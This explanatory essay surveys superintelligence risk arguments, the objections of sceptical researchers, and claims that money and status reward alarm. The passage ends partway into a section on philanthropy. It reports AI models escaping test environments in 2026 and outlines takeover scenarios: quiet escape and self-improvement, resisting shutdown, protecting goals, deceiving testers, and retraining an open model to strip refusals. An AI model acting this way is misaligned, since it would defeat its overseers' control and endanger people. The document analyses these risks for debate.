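# Why some AI researchers reject superintelligence risk arguments, and whether money and status reward those who make them

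## The risk argument, its supporters and the ways an incentive can distort belief

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some AI researchers think that a company that built one using methods similar to today's could lose control of it, and that the system might then kill everyone or permanently take control of humanity's future. Others think the reasoning behind this prediction is mistaken. Some of these critics also claim that people who issue the warnings are rewarded with grants, jobs, higher company valuations and public attention. Those who warn reply that there is far more money in playing the danger down.

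A risk advocate argues publicly that advanced AI poses a serious existential risk ("doomer" is the common, less polite word). A risk sceptic holds that the risk is negligible or that the arguments for it fail. The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) defines it as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early, or that most of what it could have become will be lost for good. This would include a future in which people survive but permanently lose all power to machines.

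### The argument in four premises

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, wrote one of the clearest short versions of the argument as a preface to criticising it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, put it as a series of conditionals that start from the assumption that somebody builds superhuman AI. With that assumption written out, the premises are these:

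1. People build AI systems with superhuman abilities.
2. Any such system is likely to be goal-directed, meaning that it acts so as to bring about particular outcomes.
3. The outcomes it aims at will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
4. Such systems, in the numbers likely to exist, would be able to take control of the future from humans.

If all four hold, the future is very likely to be bad.

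Grace gave three reasons to expect AI systems to have goals. First, a system that can plan how to reach an objective is worth more to its owner than one that needs a person to do the planning. Second, training may produce goal-directed systems even if nobody intends it. Third, according to "coherence arguments", a system with some goals will tend to become more consistent over time, until it behaves as if it were maximising a single score, which economists call a utility function. For example, a system that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears and prefers pears to apples will make choices that undo one another, so it has some reason to make its preferences consistent.

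The argument depends most on its third premise, which does not require the machine to be hostile. Almost any goal gives its owner a reason to acquire resources. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two still compete if there isn't enough energy for both projects. Advocates add that human values are "fragile". Yudkowsky imagines a machine that has learned everything people care about except the need to avoid boredom, and so fills the future with one perfect moment repeated over and over. A bad goal may also look like a good one for years. A system whose only goal is to maximise a company's revenue could make the company rich before it had the means to pursue revenue in ways that harm everyone else. Nobody knows how to give a powerful system one specific goal and no other.

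Grace described two ways the fourth premise could be true, one fast and one slow, and either would be enough for the argument. AI might destroy humanity quickly, with technology it designed or after an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems improve AI systems. Or it might accumulate money and power year by year because it is better at getting them than people are.

Grace thought there were gaps at every stage of the argument, and sceptical researchers have attacked every stage. The argument needs all four premises to hold, so the probability that they do is the product of their individual probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises hold. Someone who gives each premise 56 percent gets about 10 percent overall (0.56⁴ ≈ 0.098). At 70 percent each, the result is 24 percent, and at 40 percent it is under 3 percent. Few people in the debate arrive at their estimate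 this way, and disaster could also happen in ways the argument doesn't cover. Still, two people who differ only moderately on each premise can reach very different overall estimates, and a small bias repeated across all four is enough to turn an unworried person into a worried one or the reverse.

### How the argument reached the public

The argument began outside the AI industry. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, traced it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. The institute turned to the dangers instead in 2005, after its staff concluded that a superintelligence might wipe people out. Bostrom, at Oxford, discussed these ideas with its members on mailing lists for more than a decade and brought them to a wide readership in his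 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky also introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, to his institute's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. The people warning about superintelligence therefore knew those trying to build it from early on.

In 2023, two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for deep learning joined the advocates of the risk argument. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely. Yoshua Bengio had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4 he estimated 5 to 20 years. That May, both men and leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

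Most of the public first heard the argument in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. The timing helped the warning get attention, because both companies had announced over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers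 of AI development*, 2026). According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), Paul Christiano, a safety researcher long known for expecting a gradual and manageable transition, now saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". The AI researcher Gary Marcus disagreed. He took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

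Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. Many people therefore read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or, in the words of Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, "a calculated dose of fear marketing".

The other money in the dispute comes from philanthropy, much of it from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Bostrom's paper shows why reducing existential risk appeals to them. On his most conservative estimate, the future could hold 10¹⁶ human lives, so cutting that risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives in expectation. The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving (2025), which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and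 Cari Tuna. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, expects the OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy to be the next largest funders in 2026.

### Five meanings of an incentive claim

An incentive claim is a claim that people hold or voice a view because it brings them money, jobs, status or attention. The "because" can refer to at least five different processes, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

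The crudest distortion is conscious insincerity, in which speakers do not believe what they are saying. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, comes close to accusing the companies of this, arguing that their stories of rogue machines win press coverage and impress investors. Hinton has made a similar charge in the other direction. Kumar (2025), in *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'*, quoted him as saying that many people in big companies "are downplaying the risk publicly", although leaders in the field know the dangers well. Proving insincerity requires evidence that people's public statements differ from what they say or do elsewhere, such as internal messages, the testimony of colleagues or choices that cost them money. Coxon's own case can be tested this way. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had quit two months before any of his Anthropic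 equity would have vested, and so gained nothing by talking up the company, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. His evidence about other people is weaker, because it is one man's account of private conversations. The Washington Times (2026) quoted him as saying that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and "express fear privately". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, lent this some support when he wrote that concern increases with employees' seniority.

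Motivated reasoning is sincere reasoning that bends, without the reasoner noticing, towards a conclusion he or she wants. The best-documented example on the sceptical side is Bengio's account of himself in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He recalled reading the case for existential risk in a draft of a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, following it intellectually, and then "somehow looking the other way", because accepting it would have meant doubting the worth of his life's work. On the other side, a safety researcher whose career matters only if the danger is real has a reason to believe in it, and Coxon told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China can help people at Anthropic justify pressing on. Because motivated reasoners are sincere, private emails or lie detector tests showing that they believe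 what they say would not rule out bias. Testing for it would require comparing people who know the same things but stand to gain differently, or following one person as his or her stakes change. Even Bengio's account is hard to interpret, because he also said that the systems of the time were so incompetent that it was difficult to feel threatened, and those systems later improved. He may not be able to tell how much of his earlier calm was bias and how much was a reasonable reading of the evidence.

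People also adopt the opinions of a group whose respect they want, even when no money is involved. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport attributed the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to a Silicon Valley ideology of salvation through technology, but said this was a guess. Campos and Schiff reported a related complaint that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and partly blamed the culture of LessWrong, the blog where Yudkowsky's followers developed their shared vocabulary. On the sceptics' side, a professor of machine learning might laugh at talk of extinction because the colleagues who review his papers laugh at it. Bengio told TIME that people will hold inconsistent beliefs to save face or to "fit into groups". Conformity should produce a difference between what people write anonymously and what they sign, or a drift in newcomers' opinions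 towards the local norm after they arrive, but Newport offered neither kind of evidence.

A group's views can be lopsided even if every member reasoned well and nobody changed their mind. This is a selection effect, which arises from who joins, who gets hired and who leaves. Imagine 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 100 worry about extinction. If 50 of the worried and 9 of the others take jobs in AI safety, 85 percent of safety researchers will be worried, against 10 percent of the whole field. An outsider who hears the safety researchers agree with one another learns mostly how they were recruited. At AI companies, selection may work in the opposite direction. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists worried people who quit, among them Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left it in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company,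 although the refusal could have cost him $2 million. Each such departure leaves the remaining staff slightly less worried on average. But some worried people return or stay. Christiano returned to OpenAI in September 2026 to sit on its board and safety committee, and Marks's remark about seniority is hard to reconcile with a company that has lost its worried staff. Measuring a selection effect requires knowing what people thought before they arrived and what those who left thought when they went.

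Another mechanism is amplification, in which funders or journalists give some sincere people a larger audience than others. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's resignation with earlier ones. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, which Lichtenberg considered nearly identical, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg attributed the difference partly to the public having turned against data centres in the meantime, and partly to an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that gains plausibility simply because people keep hearing it. True beliefs can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of the audience is not evidence of whether the warning is right. The comparison is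 also imperfect because, unlike the earlier posts, Coxon's was confirmed by a serving head of alignment and followed a summer in which models escaped. Amplification can also favour sceptics such as Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried, and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Investors who back such a company raise its founder's profile whether or not they care about his views on extinction. Testing for amplification requires a record of what many people said and who then received grants and airtime, but not evidence about anyone's state of mind.

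Accusers seldom say which of these they mean. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that warnings of extinction can double as advertising for the technology's power, which would be true even of a perfectly honest warning. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed, which could describe either deliberate deceit or a sincere belief promoted with a large publicity budget. The headline of Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) suggests a con, but the writer, Richard Seymour, did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger "really believe all they say in good faith". He is therefore not accusing them of insincerity, and the reader has to work out what remains of the charge.

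The defence can likewise rebut a charge of dishonesty without addressing selection effects. Alexander observed that critics attribute different motives to the companies, such as hyping the product, distracting people from present harms, or winning rules that shut out smaller rivals. He then cited a transcript from October 2013 in which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, debated the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky, at a time when Amodei had no AI company and no job in technology. The transcript is strong evidence that Amodei did not make up his fears to sell shares, but it is not evidence against a selection effect, which would produce companies founded by people who had already worried about superintelligence for years.

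## The reasons sceptical researchers give for rejecting the argument

The risk argument's four premises may be true or false regardless of how someone came to believe it. Sceptical researchers have attacked every premise on technical or philosophical grounds, without mentioning anyone's motives. They have also objected that nobody can test the argument, and that discussing it does harm by drawing attention away from other problems.

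### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

Yann LeCun's best-known objection is that being intelligent does not make a system want to dominate. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) breaks the case he made on the Lex Fridman podcast into twelve premises. His case depends mostly on three of them: an intelligent system need not have a drive for power, designers can control how an AI behaves, and general AI will arrive gradually, which leaves time to improve the guardrails. LeCun compared this with jet engines, which engineers made safe through decades of small improvements. About five other speakers added an evolutionary explanation: humans compete for dominance because natural selection favoured ancestors who did, and a machine designed by engineers has no such ancestry. If this is right, machines may still have goals, as the second premise of the risk argument requires,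 but the third premise fails because people will have chosen those goals.

The usual reply accepts that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, but holds that the danger doesn't depend on one. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. It is hard to specify exactly what we want, as King Midas found when his food turned to gold. And almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources, keep running, become more capable and stop people from changing the goal, which Bostrom calls "instrumental convergence". A system whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to want more computers and to resist being switched off, even though it had no wish to dominate.

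LeCun can answer that designers will notice such behaviour and remove it, so the dispute is then about how much control designers have. Truong and colleagues traced the disagreement to the same question when they compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. One of Yampolskiy's reasons is that nobody designs a modern AI in detail. Its abilities emerge from a training process that its developers understand poorly. This fairly describes how companies train large models, and it weakens the comparison with jet engines, since engineers choose every part of an engine. But it doesn't establish that control is impossible. Developers get current models to behave as intended most of the time, and the escapes of summer 2026 are evidence only that they sometimes fail.

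Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, has a different reason for doubting the third premise. In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, she said she did not believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon gave a more careful version of this objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022). They argued that the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Outthinking people at everything requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's own goals, but relentlessly pursuing a foolish goal requires only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a fixed end. A machine with general intelligence might examine its goal and drop it.

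Advocates reply that understanding a value is different from being moved by it. A good confidence trickster understands what his victims care about without caring about it himself. A machine that reflected on its goals would also have to judge them by some standard, and its only standards would be those that training had given it. I think this reply defeats the claim that a superintelligence would have to be kind, but it doesn't answer Müller and Cannon's milder point that nobody has shown a mind capable of reflection would keep whatever goal it started with.

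### Whether current methods lead to superintelligence

The first premise, that people will build superhuman AI, drew the most confident objections. LeCun argued that general AI requires advances in memory, reasoning, planning and "world modelling", which means giving a system an internal picture of how things behave so that it can predict the effects of its actions. In a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Gary Marcus argued that networks that learn statistical patterns will keep failing on unfamiliar cases unless engineers combine them with explicit symbols and rules. Mitchell expected the big advance to come from robots that experience the world as a child does. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues listed similar faults in the systems of 2023, which were easy to fool, made up falsehoods and sometimes got cause and effect wrong.

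These objections hold that learning from text alone leaves something out, and predict that progress will therefore stall well short of human ability, at least for a long time. The prediction has not held up. By late 2026 AI systems had proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, and they often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is hard to describe such systems as unable to reason or plan. The claim about text is easier to defend, partly because developers, besides giving their models more text, trained them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers and connected them to tools. A sceptic can say that these additions supplied some or all of what was missing, and that competence in the physical world needs others. But this does little to answer worries about what the improved systems will do.

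Even if sceptics are right that progress will be slow, that only postpones the problem. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, made this point by assuming from the start that somebody has built a superintelligence, whether from language models or by other means, and whether soon or in many decades. The reasons for concern about what happens next are the same in each case. Timing still matters for deciding what to do now. Two speakers in the collection that Truong and colleagues studied argued that if the danger is centuries away, people alive today can do little about it and later generations will be better placed to act. That argument is reasonable for someone who expects the danger to be centuries away, but much weaker for someone who expects it within years.

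Another objection is to the intelligence explosion that some advocates expect. One podcast guest argued that intelligence depends on brain, body and surroundings together, so improving one part only creates a bottleneck somewhere else. The guest added that science already improves its own tools, yet uses exponentially growing resources to make roughly linear progress. This objection doesn't depend on current methods having a ceiling, and the progress of 2025 and 2026 doesn't refute it, because companies were spending far more on computers over the same period. However, it doesn't address the slower route to takeover that Grace described.

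### What a clever machine could actually do

Some sceptics accept that AI may become extremely capable but deny that this would make it powerful, which challenges the fourth premise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguished between inventing AI methods, building useful products and spreading those products through the economy. Methods can improve in months. Products take longer because they must work reliably in messy settings. Adoption takes longer still because people must change their habits, firms must reorganise and regulators must be satisfied that hospitals or aircraft will remain safe. Factory owners needed decades to benefit from electricity because they first had to rebuild their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take about as long to transform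 the economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished intelligence from power, which they defined as the ability to change one's surroundings. In their view, humans are powerful mainly because of their tools and institutions, and people can use AI as one more tool. In some tasks, they argued, there may be little room to improve on human performance, because the limit comes from the world rather than from human ability. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is important because many takeover scenarios begin with an AI persuading someone to do something.

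Richards and colleagues argued that when one species has caused the extinction of another, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting or overconsumption, or by altering the environment, and that intelligence was not the deciding factor. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, including many that were more intelligent than plants. AI does none of these three things to humans at present. People supply it with energy, chips and cables, and a superintelligence would "presumably recognize that fact and seek to preserve humanity", much as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. To do without people, it would need automated mines, ships, power stations and chip factories, and Richards and colleagues expected robotics to advance much more slowly than software.

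This is a good argument against sudden extinction, but Richards and colleagues conceded that a superintelligence might find humans superfluous once the whole supply chain was automated. Until then, dependence gives a machine a reason to keep people alive and working, but not to leave them in charge, just as a farmer depends on cattle but still controls them. Another podcast guest argued that AI could not end the species because it would need human infrastructure, so if civilisation collapsed, the machines would stop and some people would remain. That may also be true, but an existential catastrophe need not involve extinction.

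Swoboda and colleagues thought that physical dependence offered little protection, because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, impersonate people, shape public opinion, and break into the computer networks of banks and armies. But their case relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. They took it to include persuasion and planning, and inferred that such a system would get what it needed. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that beyond some level, better performance in a domain may bring no further benefit. A definition cannot settle how much money a perfect trader could make before other traders adapted, or whether a perfect persuader could talk a general into a coup.

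The evidence for the forecast of slow adoption is mixed. More than a billion people were using AI by late 2026, far sooner than comparable numbers used electricity, but economists could not yet point to a large rise in national productivity. Programmers adopted AI fastest, which matters for the risk argument because AI companies are made up of programmers. Such a company could use AI to build better AI long before hospitals or shipping firms had worked out how to use it.

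### Whether anyone has to deploy a dangerous system

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that one can always imagine an all-powerful doomsday computer, and that "the way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one". Narayanan and Kapoor offered a more practical version of this argument. A machine that took its instructions so literally that it would destroy the world to make paperclips would first fail at much smaller jobs, and no sensible company would then give it a bigger one. In their view, a machine has to earn trust in stages, and people can refuse to continue at any stage.

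Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed this line of thought as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after humanity had passed several checkpoints.
2. At these checkpoints people decide whether to build it, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down if it becomes threatening.
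3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by deciding well.

They found the later checkpoints the least convincing. By the time people wanted to shut a superintelligence down, it might have copied itself to other computers or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage. They thought the decision whether to build it at all was more promising, but it would help only if people recognised the danger beforehand and every developer then held back. The danger could be hard to recognise because abilities sometimes appear in new models without warning, and developers understand little of what happens inside them. No laboratory held back in 2023 when the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful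 systems.

The third premise also supports less optimism than sceptics draw from it. A driver can brake at every junction, and some drivers still crash. Strictly, the conclusion is only that disaster is avoidable, which most risk advocates already believe; the call for a pause was an attempt to use one of the checkpoints. The argument counts against the risk only if people are likely to use their opportunities to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor's staged testing makes that more plausible for clumsy machines, whose faults would show early. It is less reassuring about a machine that could tell when it was being tested and behave well until the test ended. One of Yampolskiy's premises is that no test can rule out such deception.

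Nielsen considered a broader version of the objection and called it the best response a sceptic has. It holds that societies mostly let people innovate and deal with problems as they arise, and that existing institutions largely overcame the early dangers of thousands of inventions for every leaded petrol or asbestos. Nielsen expected this to keep working in the short term, but worried about a jump too large for institutions to follow. Admiral William Leahy, an adviser to President Truman who had taught physics and chemistry, told Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

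Nielsen fears human misuse of superintelligence rather than a rogue machine. A superintelligence that answered questions truthfully would speed up the discovery of cheap ways to kill very large numbers of people, and somebody might use one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about an apocalypse in the 1990s with sarin gas and biological weapons, and failed partly because it lacked competence. A company can train its model to refuse such requests, but the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model into a much more helpful guide to pandemic agents. The advice not to build a superintelligence therefore works only if every capable group in the world follows it. However, it is uncertain whether such a cheap and unstoppable weapon is possible, and Nielsen admitted that nobody yet knows of one.

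Many sceptics agree that people will misuse AI and conclude that people are therefore the problem. Eight speakers on the podcast took roughly this view. Swoboda and colleagues called it the "argument from human frailty", where frailty covers ignorance, carelessness and malice in those who design, use or regulate a technology:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only where there is human frailty.
2. If so, reducing the relevant frailties reduces the risk.
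3. Therefore existential risk from AI can be reduced in this way.
4. We have reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios about superintelligence.

The conclusion is that such scenarios need little attention of their own.

The fifth step is the weakest. Having one good way to reduce a risk is no reason to neglect another, and working out which human failings matter most may require studying the takeover scenarios in detail. Swoboda and colleagues also doubted the first premise, because several groups of researchers, each behaving sensibly, might publish results that become dangerous only in combination. A defender could call the failure to foresee this a human frailty too, but then every accident with any technology would count as the result of frailty, and the premise would give no guidance. Swoboda and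 colleagues added that people may be unable to overcome their frailties well enough, and that there might be no second attempt after a mistake with superintelligence. I would keep the first half of the argument, which is a good reason for ordinary regulation and careful engineering, and drop the inference that nothing else is needed.

### Whether anyone can test the argument

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, published an essay in 2025 called *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. It responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares predicted that superintelligence would cause human extinction. The three founders objected that the book relies on stories and analogies, such as a comparison between training an AI and the evolution of humans, and makes few predictions that anyone could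 check before the catastrophe. In their view, the theory's defenders can count bad behaviour by today's models as support and dismiss good behaviour by saying that the models are not yet clever enough to be dangerous.

The investor Marc Andreessen had raised the same objection on the podcast, and Truong and colleagues set his reasoning beside Yudkowsky's. Andreessen held that the argument contains no testable hypothesis and contradicts itself. Yudkowsky had said that developers train AI on computers connected to the internet, and that a system that understands its situation and can find security flaws will be able to escape and will prefer to do so quietly rather than ask for help. Once on a computer that nobody is watching closely, he said, it can improve itself until it is able to kill everyone.

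The early steps of this sequence are testable, and the models that escaped in 2026 provided some evidence for them by reaching real computer systems. That shows something about ability, but it isn't evidence that a system would secretly improve itself and turn on humanity. Those later steps are the difference between a serious security problem and extinction. The objection that the whole theory has no basis in observation is therefore partly right, but it applies more to the later steps than to the early ones.

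A claim that is hard to test may still be true. Nobody could run a trial of a full nuclear war, and governments still had to decide how likely one was. The difficulty affects both sides, since no experiment on a weaker system can prove that LeCun's guardrails will hold on a stronger one. It should make everybody less confident. Two speakers on the podcast went further and argued that a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism, so any number for AI doom is meaningless. That is too strict, because people make reasonable bets on unprecedented events all the time. But Hubinger's "above 10 percent" is a considered personal judgement, with no record of past cases to support it.

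Ball pointed out how readily journalists accepted that figure. He thought they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best, and he cited the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about how news coverage was constructing expertise. The criticism has some merit, because knowing how to train a language model helps a person judge what the model can do, but helps much less in judging how governments, armies and markets would respond to it. The same limit applies to engineers who say that everything will be fine.

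### Whether the warnings draw attention from present harms

Someone could accept that all four premises may be true and still think the argument gets too much attention. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has long argued that researchers and regulators should concentrate on harms that AI systems are already causing. Richards and colleagues argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and the public takes its cues about what matters from other people. They said that mass surveillance, disinformation, biased decision-making and lost jobs would probably get less attention as a result. They objected to the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, but they did not want research on existential risk to stop.

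They compared the reasoning behind that statement to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction is also infinitely bad, then any chance of it, however small, outweighs every other problem. They pointed out that we don't treat other dangers that way. An asteroid could end humanity, yet societies spend relatively little on deflecting one. This is a fair criticism of some arguments for working on existential risk, including Bostrom's calculation of what a minute cut in the risk is worth. It doesn't apply to someone who shares Hubinger's estimate, because a one-in-ten risk is serious even if extinction is not infinitely bad. To persuade that person, a sceptic has to return to disputing the premises.

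Richards and colleagues also gave examples of policies that could conflict. Restricting the open release of models might make it harder for a dangerous system to spread, but it might also protect monopolies and make AI less transparent. Requiring scientists to fill in questionnaires about extinction could take time from checking whether their results are reproducible or their models biased. Trade-offs like these are real. Whether they add up to a serious loss is an empirical question, and one that Swoboda and colleagues tried to answer. They reconstructed the distraction argument like this:

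1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: (a) it increases hype and investment; (b) it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation; (c) it leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks; and (d) it leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today.

The conclusion is that it does distract from them.

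They doubted every part of the first premise. Investment in generative AI had risen nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they attributed that more to ChatGPT's success than to fear of extinction. Executives dominate policy discussions in many industries, usually while playing risks down. Companies respond publicly to present-day failures when their brands are at stake, as Google did when it took an image generator offline for producing historically inaccurate pictures. And in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risk. They argued that the second premise also fails if attention to one kind of AI risk makes people more attentive to the others. They conceded that some distraction is possible, since a laboratory that spends its time removing racist text from training data may be doing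 little about extinction, and vice versa.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Concern about present harms might have grown alongside talk of extinction, but less than it would have without that talk. Testing this requires comparing people who have heard the warnings with similar people who haven't.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, made that comparison in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so they could not change their hypotheses to fit the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about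 catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the larger concern throughout.

That is strong evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, in which the public can worry about only one risk at a time. It is weaker evidence about the form that Richards and colleagues cared about most. Survey participants give up nothing by reading headlines for a few minutes, whereas a legislative committee that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for other issues. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on committees, research funders or university departments.

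### Where the two sides part

Truong and colleagues tried to find out which objections people rely on by studying 463 transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, recorded between 2018 and April 2025. Two language models independently extracted each speaker's reasoning about AI, and a third compared and merged the results. The models broke each argument into a conclusion and a list of premises, which they labelled as facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions or moral judgements. They also added premises that an argument needed but the speaker had left unsaid. On extinction, the researchers found 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic conclusions. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and looked for the earliest premise at which the two chains of reasoning conflicted.

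Of the 1,118 pairs, 1,072 contained a real disagreement. About 37 percent of these began with a claim about what causes what and 27 percent with a forecast. Only about 1 percent began with a moral judgement, since almost everyone on both sides thinks extinction would be bad. A September 2026 revision enlarged the analysis to 7,477 pairs. Claims about causes (40 percent) and forecasts (26 percent) were again the most common, but the share for value judgements rose to 11 percent and the share for definitions fell from 17 to 4 percent. These large shifts suggest that the smaller categories depend a lot on how the language models assign labels. When Truong and colleagues grouped the causal disputes by theme, they repeatedly found versions of the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy, in which one side regards AI as something people design and the other regards it as something that emerges from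 a process people don't fully control.

The revision also catalogued the arguments on each side. The most common one among the optimists, used by ten speakers, was that no credible near-term path to superintelligence exists. Events have weakened this argument the most. Richards and colleagues' argument from dependence can hold for longer, because it rests on the pace of robotics and construction, but it too would fail if those caught up. How close superintelligence is doesn't affect the strength of the claim that intelligence brings no drive to dominate, Müller and Cannon's point about reflection, or the argument that people are the real danger. It does partly affect the complaint about distraction, because present harms are just as real when superintelligence is near, but the case for giving superintelligence a smaller share of attention gets weaker.

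Very few speakers explained the other side's view by its motives. The catalogue on extinction contains 216 assignments of arguments to 70 lines of reasoning. In one, a speaker traces talk of existential risk to status anxiety, arguing that eminent men in science are used to being the cleverest people around and that a cleverer machine threatens that. On the other side, six speakers share a line of reasoning about complacency, which includes the claim that researchers and institutions engage in motivated reasoning or denial because the risks are unsettling. These seven assignments are about 3 percent of the total. Nielsen also thought it "too glib" to explain the disagreement by self-interest, and attributed most of it to sincere differences in assumptions.

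However, the method probably undercounts accusations, because Truong and colleagues kept only conclusions about the risks and effects of AI. A guest's aside that the other side was in it for the money could easily have been left out. Truong and colleagues also took no position on why speakers held their premises. A guest's arguments about guardrails and jet engines could reflect good technical reasons, a large shareholding, or both.

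## The case that philanthropic money and status reward alarm

Guests on the Lex Fridman podcast rarely cited motives to explain their opponents' views, but essayists, journalists and politicians often do. Many of them focus on risk advocates who work for charities, universities and think tanks rather than for AI companies. They argue that a few very rich donors who believe AI may destroy humanity pay people who agree with them, so the public hears far more alarm than it otherwise would.

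### Baptists, bootleggers and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, made the best-known version of this charge in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrowed its framework from the economist Bruce Yandle, who used it in 1983 to explain why some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them, while bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol without competition from the shops.

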